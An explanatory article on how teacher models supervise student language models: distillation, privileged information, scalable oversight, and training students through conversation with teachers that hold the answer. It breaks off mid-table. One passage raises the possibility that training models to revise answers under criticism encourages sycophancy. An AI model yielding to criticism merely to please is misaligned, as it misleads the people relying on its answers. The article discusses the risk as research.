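# Teacher models that know the answer: supervising a student language model in dialogue

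## What does it mean for one language model to teach another?

In machine learning, a teacher is a model whose answers, scores, probabilities or replies help train or guide another model, the student. Developers use teachers to transfer a large model's capabilities to a smaller one, to combine several specialist models in one, and to train a model to do unaided what it could at first do only with extra material in its prompt (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Developers usually assume that the teacher is right. Their reasons differ from case to case, and where the assumption is likely to fail depends on those reasons.

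### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. For any stretch of text it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The system picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so each choice depends on the earlier ones, including any mistakes.

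Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine the logits. To fine-tune a model on examples, a developer supplies finished answers, and each update makes the tokens of an answer slightly more probable given the tokens before them. The model learns to reproduce the text, including any errors.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt and receives a single number, the reward, as a grade. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-reward attempts and less likely to repeat those it made in low-reward ones. The reward can come from a verifier, such as a program that runs unit tests on code, or from a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

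Distillation puts the teacher's entire probability distribution in the place of the one correct next token. If the teacher gives token $a$ the probability $q(a)$ and the student gives it $\pi(a)$, training minimises

$$-\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

at each position, and this sum is smallest when the two distributions are the same. Fine-tuning on examples is the special case in which $q$ puts all its probability on a single token.

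### Four forms of supervision

Song and Zheng distinguish between a supervisor that supplies an answer, one that judges a response, and one that predicts a distribution over the next token. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also count critiques as supervision, alongside labels and reward signals. Together, these accounts give four forms of supervision: a label, a score, token probabilities, and a reply in conversation.

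Suppose a student has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, adds the two products and answers 398. The second product should be 68, so the right answer is 408.

A teacher that supervises by label gives the correct answer, 408. The developer can fine-tune the student on that answer, which makes the student more likely to produce it for this question. The label doesn't show where the student made its mistake, though a label that includes the full working would at least contain the correct step.

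A teacher that supervises by score gives the attempt a 0. This provides even less information for training the student, because a zero identifies neither the right answer nor the faulty step. Reinforcement learning compensates by using many attempts. If the student attempts the problem eight times and reaches 408 in three of them, the update can favour whatever those three attempts did differently. If all eight fail, their scores are identical, so the update has no basis for favouring any of them.

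Token probabilities let the teacher correct the student at the exact point of an error. The teacher processes the student's working up to "17 × 4 =" and computes its probabilities for what comes next. Suppose the student gave 58 a probability of 60 per cent and 68 a probability of 30 per cent, while the teacher gives them 1 per cent and 97 per cent. Distillation shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at that point. But later, after "340 + 58 =", the same teacher may well favour 398, because the addition is correct even though the 58 is wrong. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead once the student's text contains an error. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, whereas the other three forms need only its text or its verdict.

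The last teacher replies in words, telling the student to check 17 × 4. The student keeps the 340, redoes the second product and answers 408. The reply changes none of the student's parameters, but becomes part of the text from which the student computes its next tokens. It therefore helps only a student that can use it, and its effect ends with the conversation unless the student is trained on the exchange. A reply can also give away too much. If the teacher writes that the answer is 408, the student can just copy it, and the reply is then no different from a label. This is called leakage, and it is a constant worry in conversational training.

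The four forms require different abilities from the teacher. To give a score, it only has to tell a right answer from a wrong one, while to give a label it needs the answer itself. A teacher with "408" in its prompt can do both as well as any mathematician. To give useful token probabilities or replies, the teacher must also be able to diagnose the student's error, and the number 408 isn't enough to show that the student went wrong at 17 × 4 rather than at 17 × 20 or in the addition. Much of what follows depends on this difference between having the answer and being able to diagnose an error.

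### Three reasons to treat a teacher as correct

Ground truth is the correct answer to a task, or a check that decides whether an answer is correct. A "ground-truth teacher" is one whose supervision everyone involved assumes matches the ground truth. The term is not settled, and it covers three different situations. A stronger teacher is trusted because it is more capable than the student. An informed teacher has information that the student lacks, such as a reference solution. An oracle teacher is correct because an experiment defines it as correct.

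Trust in stronger teachers goes back to the problem of replacing many neural networks with one. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than any one of them, but running such an ensemble for large numbers of users takes too much computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed how to compress an ensemble into a single small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the approach further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called it distillation. Their central observation was that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information about which things resemble which. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a many times larger one than it gives to a carrot. An ordinary label leaves out this information. Raising the temperature in the softmax makes the small probabilities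 large enough for a student to learn from.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, but only after they raised its internal bias towards answering "3" to the level that worked best on the test. It had evidently learned a good deal about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

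Hinton and colleagues found that distillation improved when the student also trained on the correct labels, with a lower weight than the teacher's outputs. A stronger teacher is a good source but can still be wrong, so they used the correct labels, where available, to pull the student back towards the right answer.

The idea of an informed teacher has a separate origin. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, complained that the teacher plays no important role in ordinary machine learning, where it supplies only labelled examples. A human teacher adds explanations, comments and comparisons. They called such additions privileged information (earlier, hidden information), which is available to the student during training but not afterwards.

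Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of biopsy images. The task is to decide from the pixels alone whether tissue is cancerous, because a surgeon may need an answer before a pathologist has time to look. Training can also use the pathologists' written reports on past cases. The learner receives triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x$ is the image, $x^*$ the report and $y$ the diagnosis, and has to find a rule that predicts $y$ from $x$ alone.

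Vapnik and Izmailov wanted to explain why people seem to need far fewer examples than machines do. In statistical learning theory, the bound on a learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, if some available rule fits the training data perfectly. If none does, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They estimate that bounds of the same order require 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second. They argue that a good teacher's explanations can move a learner from the slow rate towards the fast one.

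For language models, the privileged information is often a worked solution, and the teacher can be a copy of the student. Song and Zheng describe methods in which the copy receives the solution in its prompt and then supervises the original. The model that answered 398 might well assign more probability to 68 at the critical step if its prompt included the correct working.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, showed that one procedure covers both traditions. The teacher trains on $x^*$ and $y$, then produces softened probabilities for each example. The student trains on $x$, with a mixture of the true labels and those probabilities as its targets. If $x^*$ and $x$ are the same and the student is much smaller than the teacher, this is Hinton's distillation. If $x^*$ is privileged, it reduces to Vapnik's scheme, in which the teacher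 is the simpler model. For example, a small classifier that reads pathologists' reports can teach a larger one that has to work from pixels. A teacher can therefore be better informed than its student without being more capable, so a weak teacher could conceivably give a strong student correct supervision if someone gives the teacher the answer.

Oracle teachers are a research tool. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a system strays from what people want when developers optimise it against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of the humans. They used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and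 Farias (2026) use the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generating feedback with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and training proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion.

Researchers can measure how the proxy diverges from the gold model whether or not the gold model agrees with real people, but that agreement matters a great deal for drawing conclusions about people. An oracle teacher cannot be wrong within the experiment, whereas a stronger teacher can fail on tasks that are too hard for it, and an informed teacher can receive a faulty solution or misapply a correct one.

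The literature uses the terms "teacher" and "oracle teacher" inconsistently. *Oracle Teacher* (2021) describes a network for recognising speech and text that receives the correct output as an additional input, which makes it an informed teacher in the terms above. Vapnik and Izmailov use "oracle teacher" for an ideal teacher that could tell the student exactly how far the best possible rule misses on each example, and they add that no real teacher has those figures. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) defines a "teacher-student scenario" in which the teacher generates the data from ground-truth values hidden from the student, so the teacher is right by construction. *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* distinguishes a "true teacher" from the several other teachers whose outputs the student learns from.

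### When nobody holds the answer

All of this assumes that a correct answer is available. AI safety researchers worry about cases where it isn't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

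Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a shortage of time. Its example is a cleaning robot that has to learn from quick checks for visible dirt, although a person could assess its work properly in a few hours. Bowman and colleagues extend the problem to models that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

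In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong student trained on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms that teacher. Burns and colleagues found this consistently when they fine-tuned large models on labels from small ones. The small models stood in for humans supervising superhuman systems.

Work on scalable oversight mostly tries to improve the supervisor, while work on weak-to-strong generalisation tries to get better results from a weak one. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the two approaches as complementary and combines them. Both approaches reverse the usual relation between teacher and student, but their experiments still depend on ground truth. Burns and colleagues need correct labels to measure their students' performance, and they acknowledge that no such labels will exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

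Researchers worry about teachers that lack the answer, but the supervision they can measure comes from teachers that have it. How much they can learn about the first case from the second depends largely on why the student improves. If a reply helps by directing the student to the right step, a teacher without the answer may still be able to help, as long as it can spot a doubtful step. If the student improves because the teacher's labels, scores or hints reveal the answer, little of that benefit will remain when the teacher doesn't know it.

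## Can a student learn from what a teacher says, without labels or rewards?

If a student answers "bedroom" and the teacher replies "No, the answer is kitchen", the reply corrects the student even though nobody has recorded it as a label or turned it into a score. Weston (2016) asked whether a model could learn from such replies in *Dialog-based Language Learning*. His student was a small network that chose its answers from a list. It predated today's language models by years, but the work is still useful because Weston varied the teacher's reply one step at a time.

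### Learning by predicting the reply

Weston's teacher was a script with access to the correct answers. Weston took the questions from two datasets, bAbI and MovieQA. bAbI consists of very short stories in which people move between rooms, followed by questions such as where Mary is. The student trained on 1,000 of these questions. MovieQA has roughly 96,000 training questions about films and a database of about 85,000 facts.

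Weston built ten versions of the conversation for each dataset. In the first, the student only observes an expert who always answers correctly. In the second, the teacher responds to each answer with a variant of yes or no. When the student is wrong, the teacher in the third version also gives the correct answer, the teacher in the fourth gives only a hint at its category ("No, they are downstairs"), and the teacher in the fifth gives a fact that settles the question. Correct answers also earn a reward, a signal outside the text that Weston compares to a nod. The sixth version keeps the third's corrections but drops half the rewards, and the seventh drops them all. The eighth mixes expert answers with yes-or-no replies. In the last two, a student that answers wrongly asks for help and receives either the answer or a relevant fact.

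Weston generated the answers in these conversations beforehand with a fixed policy that was right 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the time, so the student was learning from transcripts of another speaker's successes and mistakes. Plain imitation copies all the answers, including the wrong ones, while reward-based imitation copies only the rewarded ones and has nothing to copy when there are no rewards.

Weston's alternative, forward prediction, trains the student to predict the teacher's reply to the answer in the transcript. The network first reads the question and the story and gives each candidate answer $i$ a probability $p_i$. It then computes

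$$o = \sum_i p_i\,\bigl(y_i + \beta\,[i = a]\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is the vector that represents candidate $i$, $a$ is the answer in the transcript, and $[i=a]$ equals 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. The learned vector $\beta$ marks the answer that the speaker chose. Its total weight in $o$ is $p_a$, the probability that the student itself gives to that answer. From $o$ and its representation of the question, the network predicts the reply.

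Suppose Mary is in the kitchen, the answer in the transcript is "bedroom", and the teacher replies that this is incorrect. If the student gives "bedroom" a probability of 5 per cent, $o$ contains very little of $\beta$, and the network can learn to associate a small amount of $\beta$ with "no" and a large amount with "yes". If the student gives "bedroom" 80 per cent, it will predict "yes", and the resulting error changes the parameters that produced that probability. The network can predict the teacher's reply only if it can work out where Mary is, so it doesn't need a signal that "yes" is better than "no". After training, Weston removed the extra layers and used the probabilities $p_i$ to answer questions.

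The table gives the percentage of test questions the student answered correctly. The three figures in each cell are for training conversations in which 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the answers were right.

| Supervision | bAbI, reward-based imitation | bAbI, forward prediction | MovieQA, reward-based imitation | MovieQA, forward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert to imitate | 100 / 100 / 100 | 23 / 30 / 29 | 80 / 80 / 80 | 24 / 23 / 24 |
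| 2. Yes or no | 99 / 92 / 91 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 52 / 32 / 26 | 48 / 34 / 24 |
| 3. Correct answer supplied | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 52 / 32 / 27 | 60 / 57 / 58 |
| 4. Hint | 99 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 51 / 32 / 28 | 58 / 58 / 42 |
| 5. Supporting fact | 100 / 96 / 83 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 51 / 32 / 26 | 43 / 44 / 33 |
| 6. As 3, half the rewards | 98 / 81 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 49 / 32 / 24 | 60 / 58 / 58 |
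| 7. As 3, no rewards | 20 / 22 / 29 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 22 / 21 / 21 | 60 / 53 / 58 |
| 8. Expert mixed with yes or no | 99 / 98 / 98 | 28 / 64 / 67 | 63 / 53 / 51 | 46 / 31 / 23 |
| 9. Answer on request | 99 / 89 / 83 | 23 / 15 / 21 | 52 / 34 / 26 | 67 / 52 / 44 |
| 10. Supporting fact on request | 99 / 96 / 84 | 23 / 30 / 48 | 52 / 34 / 27 | 51 / 44 / 35 |

Weston singles out the seventh row, where forward prediction almost solves bAbI without rewards. But the teacher in that version still supplies the correct answer after every mistake, so the student may have learned only to extract a label from a sentence. The second row is a stricter test, because forward prediction ignores the rewards and learns only from the teacher's yes or no. It reached 93 per cent when half the answers in the transcripts were right, but 54 and 30 per cent when few were. When only 1 per cent of the answers are right,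 almost every reply is "no", which the network can predict without knowing anything about the story. Adding a hint raised the 54 per cent to 99.

The wrong answers also have to vary. Weston's policy chose them evenly from the alternatives. When he changed it so that half the wrong answers were "bathroom", accuracy in the yes-or-no version fell from 93 to 68 per cent.

On MovieQA, the student reached about 60 per cent accuracy by learning from replies that contained the correct answer and 80 per cent by imitating an expert, so it learned less from a correction in a sentence than from the same answer given as a label. Training on both objectives at once worked best. When half the answers were right, it averaged 69 per cent across the ten versions, compared with 52 per cent for either method alone.

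### Human teachers, and students that ask

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* that a policy has to know the answers to be right exactly half the time. A real student starts with random guesses and has to learn from the teacher's replies to them. The researchers therefore let the student answer, trained it on the teacher's replies, and had it answer again to collect more replies.

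Forward prediction then became unstable. Over six rounds on bAbI, with the sixth kind of supervision, accuracy went from 99 to 96, 100, 30, 100 and 29 per cent. Once the student was nearly always right, it received too few negative replies and began to predict the same reply every time. Its answers got worse, the negative replies returned, and it recovered. Li and colleagues fixed this by training equally on each type of reply, or by making the student answer at random half the time.

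Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, also took the place of the scripted teacher. They saw the correct answers and replied in their own words to 10,000 answers from a student that had already trained on 1,000 labelled questions. The labelled questions alone gave 33.3 per cent on the test, forward prediction on the workers' replies gave 35.8 per cent, and combining the two gave 43.1 per cent. Adding a reward for every correct answer raised this only to 44.1 per cent. The rewards were therefore nearly redundant when the student learned from the replies, though it had first trained on labels.

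*Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), a second study by the same group, is about students that ask for help before they answer. In its nine tasks about films, the student was given a misspelt question, couldn't identify which of its facts was relevant, or lacked a fact it needed. It could ask the teacher to rephrase the question, point out the relevant fact or supply the missing answer.

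Asking questions helped as long as the student could also ask during the test. In the task where the teacher points out the relevant fact, a student that could ask in both training and the test got 98.5 per cent right, and one that never asked got 88.3 per cent. A student that asked in training but could not ask during the test did worst, at 71.6 per cent. Li and colleagues compare it to a pupil who has come to depend on the teacher. The order was the same with human teachers and a missing fact. The student that could ask throughout got 79.7 per cent, the one that never asked got 30.8 per cent, and the one that could ask only in training got 13.7 per cent.

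This dependence was largely avoidable. When the student asked questions in only half of its training conversations, it scored 87.0 per cent on the relevant-fact task without help and 98.5 per cent with it. In another experiment, asking questions reduced the student's reward. Students with all the facts stopped asking at a smaller penalty than less prepared students, whose accuracy fell as they asked less.

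### Questioning a teacher that has read the document

Weston's student could use a reply only after training on thousands of them, but a present-day language model can use one immediately, within the conversation. *INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model learns this way. It used 1,347 contexts consisting of song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images, chosen from after December 2023 so that the models would not have seen them in training. Only the teacher has the context. The student asks five questions, one per turn, and takes a nine-question quiz after each reply. The student's parameters never change.

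GPT-4o mini scored 47.9 per cent on the text quizzes without help and 73.7 per cent after five turns of asking a teacher questions. Across seven models, the gains ranged from 12 to 26 percentage points. Kendapadi and colleagues also tested students that had read a short written lesson on the material without asking questions. Averaged over the text material, none of the seven models matched its lesson-only score within five turns of questioning, and GPT-4o mini remained about five points short of the 78.8 per cent it scored with the lesson alone. The abstract's claim that questioning matches the lesson in as few as five turns describes the best case. Combining the lesson with questions raised scores by only about two points over the lesson alone.

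Using a weaker teacher made surprisingly little difference. Llama 8B learned about as much from another Llama 8B as from Llama 70B, with scores differing by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Llama 70B lost at most 1.4 points when Llama 8B taught it. However, both teachers could read the document, and the questions were mostly about its contents. The students had also already received a lesson, which left little for either teacher to add.

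Dialogue also made up for a weak lesson. On film plots, students scored 51.0 per cent with a lesson written by Llama 8B and 58.7 per cent with one written by GPT-4o. After five questions, the scores were 61.0 and 61.7 per cent. A teacher with access to the source can supply what the lesson left out, even if the teacher is no more capable than the student.

In another experiment, which bears on whether the student has to ask the questions itself, they gave Llama 8B the transcript of a conversation between two Llama 70B models. Its average score rose from 38 per cent to about 61.5 with the borrowed transcripts and 60.6 with its own conversations. These figures suggest that reading another conversation helped as much as holding one, as one would expect if the benefit lies in the information in the transcript. But they conclude that passive exposure cannot replace active questioning, because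 the borrowed transcripts brought no significant improvement over the student's own conversations.

### A teacher that withholds the answer

In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested conversation on mathematics and programming, which are harder cases than looking up facts. They told the teacher to answer the student's questions but never to give the solution. The teacher was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and the students were two models with 7 billion each. They chose test problems that a strong model could solve and the students mostly couldn't, so the students' scores started near zero.

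They scored the students by Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A student that is right one time in five has a Pass@5 of $1-0.8^5$, or about 0.67. This is much higher than its single-answer accuracy of 0.2, which matters when interpreting the gains that follow.

Over a conversation of six turns, counting both speakers, Pass@5 in mathematics rose by 0.85 for the Qwen student and 0.78 for the Mistral one. In programming the gains were 0.47 and 0.65. Ambati and colleagues then trained the students to ask better questions, using later success as the measure of a question:

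1. At each of its turns, the student, or a stronger model acting as a guide, writes several candidate questions.
2. The teacher replies to each of them separately.
3. After each reply, the student attempts the problem $k$ times, which gives every question a Pass@k score.
4. The question with the highest score becomes the "chosen" one, and each of the others forms a preference pair with it as "rejected".

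Training first fine-tunes the student on the chosen questions. Direct preference optimisation then makes the chosen question in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. No person has to judge the questions, but the procedure needs the correct answer to every training problem to compute Pass@k. Trained students reached the untrained students' final score three turns earlier. When the students wrote their own candidate questions, Pass@5 over the conversation was on average about 20 per cent higher in mathematics and 7 to 8 per cent higher in programming. Candidates from a stronger model helped slightly more.

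It is less clear how much of this came from the teacher. In mathematics, the Qwen student gained about as much from a copy of itself as from a teacher ten times its size. The scoring prompt asks only for the final answer, so the student can write out its working only if it first has a conversation, which gives it several turns to do so. Ambati and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from reasoning aloud in dialogue. The teacher is told to withhold the answer but can still confirm intermediate steps, which in a simple word problem can amount to most of the solution.

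In programming the teacher clearly mattered. Teachers of 72 and 32 billion parameters raised the score by about 0.4 and 0.3, while those of 14 and 7 billion made the student worse than it had been before the conversation. The 14-billion model could solve the problems it was teaching, so its failure can't be put down to ignorance of the answer. A small teacher was good enough in INTERACT, where it had to find a passage and repeat it, but not here, where it had to work out what the student was missing. (Teachers that are actually mistaken raise further problems, discussed later.)

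### When the teacher is gone

INTERACT and *Socratic Students* both measure assisted accuracy, the share of tasks that a student solves with the teacher's help. The conversation is still in the prompt when the student answers, so a higher score shows that the replies contain information the student can use. It doesn't show that the student would do better on a new problem by itself (its unassisted accuracy). In INTERACT the student's parameters never changed, so any benefit ended with the conversation. *Socratic Students* does change the parameters, but it trains the student to ask questions and tests it with the teacher present. Both teams call lasting retention an open problem.

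Training on conversations does not guarantee it either, as Li and colleagues' dependent student had already shown. Song, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a current model in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026). They rewarded Llama 8B for its first answer and for a second one written after a larger model's critique. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the model's unaided first answers were right 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques. One of their three puzzle types was an exception, with first answers right 95.0 per cent of the time after training with critiques and 12.5 per cent without.

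One of Song and colleagues' remedies is a later form of forward prediction, in which the model also has to predict the critique of its own answer. This raised its unaided accuracy on the knights and knaves puzzles to 88.0 per cent. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the gain was smaller, from 52.3 to 56.7 per cent. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) does the reverse and trains the model to produce an answer that would fit given feedback. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations with a teacher that holds private information. Song and colleagues rewarded correct answers throughout, so their result shows that predicting critiques helps when added to a reward, but it leaves open whether a modern language model could learn as much from critiques alone.

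## How is a student trained in conversation with a teacher that holds the answer?

Conversation with an informed teacher can raise a model's accuracy without training, but models often fail to act on good advice. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on a differential equation. The teacher pointed out a mistaken assumption. Gemini reasoned about the objection, kept its answer and submitted it again. After a more detailed correction, it submitted the same answer a third time, without reasoning first.

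Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the use of feedback as a skill that a model can learn through training, and call their method reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL²F). Five of them, led by Jonathan Cook, published *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* in the same month, February 2026. Its method is almost the same. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on children, where it means learning how to learn from other people.

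### Turning a problem into a conversation

Both methods begin with a problem whose answer a verifier can check.

1. The student reads the problem and writes an answer.
2. The verifier compares the answer with the correct one or, in a programming task, runs tests on the code. If the answer is right, the conversation ends and earns a reward.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation together with its privileged information, which is a reference solution or the results of the tests. It then explains the mistake without revealing the answer.
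4. The student tries again. If it runs out of turns before it gets the answer right, the reward is zero.

Cook and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The state at turn $t$ is $s_t=(c_t,k_t)$, where $c_t$ is the public history of the conversation and $k_t$ is the teacher's private knowledge. The student sees only $c_t$. The two models draw their messages from the distributions

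$$u^S_t \sim \pi_S(\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad u^T_{t+1}\sim \pi_T(\cdot\mid c_t,u^S_t,k_t)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible message, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's parameters to increase the expected reward, while the teacher stays fixed. In mathematics, $k_t$ is the same solution throughout. In programming it holds the test results for the latest attempt, so it is empty at the start and changes from turn to turn.

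The only difference the method requires between the two roles is that the teacher's distribution depends on $k_t$ and the student's doesn't, so one model can play both. When the student writes 58 for 17 × 4, a copy of it with the full correct working in its prompt only has to find the line where the two calculations diverge, which is easier than doing the calculation correctly. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that, on checkable tasks, a teacher can give good feedback without being a better model, as long as it has information the student lacks. This is useful to developers of the strongest models, who, as Song and colleagues note, can't distill from a stronger one.

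Cook and colleagues trained the student with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The student holds eight conversations about each problem, and conversation $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three of the eight conversations succeed and each earns 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so a success has a weight of about 1.3 and a failure about −0.8. Training then makes everything the student wrote in a successful conversation more probable, including any wrong answer it started with. Cook and colleagues also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.7 per turn, which favours quick successes. Even so, a student can earn most of the reward by getting a problem wrong and then using the teacher's first reply to correct its answer.

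### What the student learns

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level math problems. Training conversations had at most four turns. They tested it on 500 other problems, allowing up to ten turns.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on problems and solutions, and also trained it by reinforcement learning on single answers. A conversation involves more generated text than a single answer, so they gave one version of the single-answer training 32 attempts per problem instead of eight. That version and the conversational student were about equally accurate on their first answers. The conversational student's lead then grew with each turn, and it kept improving well past the four turns it had trained on. Conversational training improved how the student responded to feedback, but it improved the student's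 ability to solve a problem alone no more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

The student's predictions during the conversations support this reading. After each of the teacher's replies, Cook and colleagues computed the probability that the student assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose over the conversation in a student fine-tuned on successful ten-turn conversations, but showed no clear trend in the untrained model.

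The skill carried over to other subjects. After training on mathematics, the student made better use of a teacher that could see the test results for its programs, although it was no better than before at writing a correct program on the first attempt. Training on 2,000 programming problems also helped in conversations about mathematics.

It also carried over to a different kind of conversation. In the benchmark *Lost in Conversation*, a simulated user reveals one piece of a problem per turn and gives no corrections. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's mathematics problems that each version of Gemma solved.

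| Training on Omni-MATH | Whole problem at once | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

All the training problems were complete from the start, so the student never practised with missing information. Conversational training still raised its score by about seven points, compared with one point for single-answer training. But the student scored 24 points lower than it did when it saw the whole problem.

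One cause of that loss is that models answer before they have the information they need. Reinforcement learning on conversations reduced this habit only slowly, because the student rarely asked a question and so rarely earned a reward for one. Cook and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage before it, called Q-priming. They generated conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, with probability $0.75^t$ at turn $t$, so that most of the questions came early. To produce each question, they showed the student its failed attempt and the teacher's solution, and told it to ask something that would bring out useful information. After both stages, the student made far fewer premature attempts at the problems given in pieces, and was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification.

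Cook and colleagues also varied the teacher's strength. Untrained Gemma solved more test problems with a stronger teacher. The teacher's strength during training made much less difference, as long as all the students had the same teacher in the test. This fits the idea that training teaches the student how to use a reply, and that a copy of the student is a good enough teacher for this. In the test, the student needs the content of the reply, and a stronger teacher provides better content.

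### From Gemini 2.5 Flash to self-criticism

Klissarov and colleagues applied the method to a stronger model that already reasons at length before it answers. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of mathematics problems harder than Omni-MATH and tested it on HardMath2, which contains applied mathematics problems from a graduate course. With feedback over several turns, the trained Flash came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a considerably larger model. Reinforcement learning on single answers improved Flash only slightly.

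They then tested the same model on other tasks. An informed teacher gave feedback on three of them: ARC-AGI (visual puzzles with an unstated rule), Codeforces (competitive programming) and Linguini (puzzles about unfamiliar languages). Another ten tasks, including poker, Wordle and maze navigation, took several turns but had no teacher.

| Test (score) | Untrained Flash | Single-answer training | RL²F |
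|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, with a teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces, with a teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini, with a teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average of ten tasks without a teacher | 46.9 | 46.5 | 51.7 |

Linguini accounts for two thirds of the improvement in the tests with a teacher. The results without a teacher were also uneven. Flash gained 19 points at sorting words into hidden groups and 12.5 in the maze, but lost nearly three at editing code.

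Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call in-context plasticity, the readiness to change an answer in response to new information. The untrained model tended to repeat itself, as it did with the differential equation, whereas the trained one followed up the teacher's hints. The researchers add that this readiness might also encourage sycophancy, but leave the question open. Their set-up gives some reason for concern, because the teacher speaks only after the verifier has rejected an answer. Every criticism the student receives during training is therefore justified, and the student never loses a reward by giving in.

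In a final experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's messages as well as its own. The student had to predict each critique from the conversation, without the solution that the teacher had seen. This is forward prediction again, applied to a far more capable model. In the test, the model criticised and revised its own answers without a teacher or the solution. It solved more problems this way than the model that received feedback from an informed teacher, which surprised the researchers.

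This is their strongest evidence that help during training can give the model an ability it keeps without the teacher. However, in their other experiments they count a problem as solved once any attempt up to that turn is right. If they do the same here, the model doesn't have to recognise which of its answers is correct, and a user without the solution couldn't tell either.

### How much of the gain comes from trying again?

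A student that gets ten attempts will solve more problems than one that gets a single attempt, even if the teacher is useless. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They used the conversational set-up of Klissarov and colleagues without the training, and had thirteen open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters serve as both students and teachers. The teachers did not see the answers. In one control, the student was only told to revise its solution. In another, it received feedback from a copy of itself.

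The table gives the average percentage of problems solved after ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| What the student receives | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to revise | 43.9 (+20.7) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 18.2 (+11.6) |
| Feedback from a copy | 48.6 (+24.7) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 26.9 (+17.1) |
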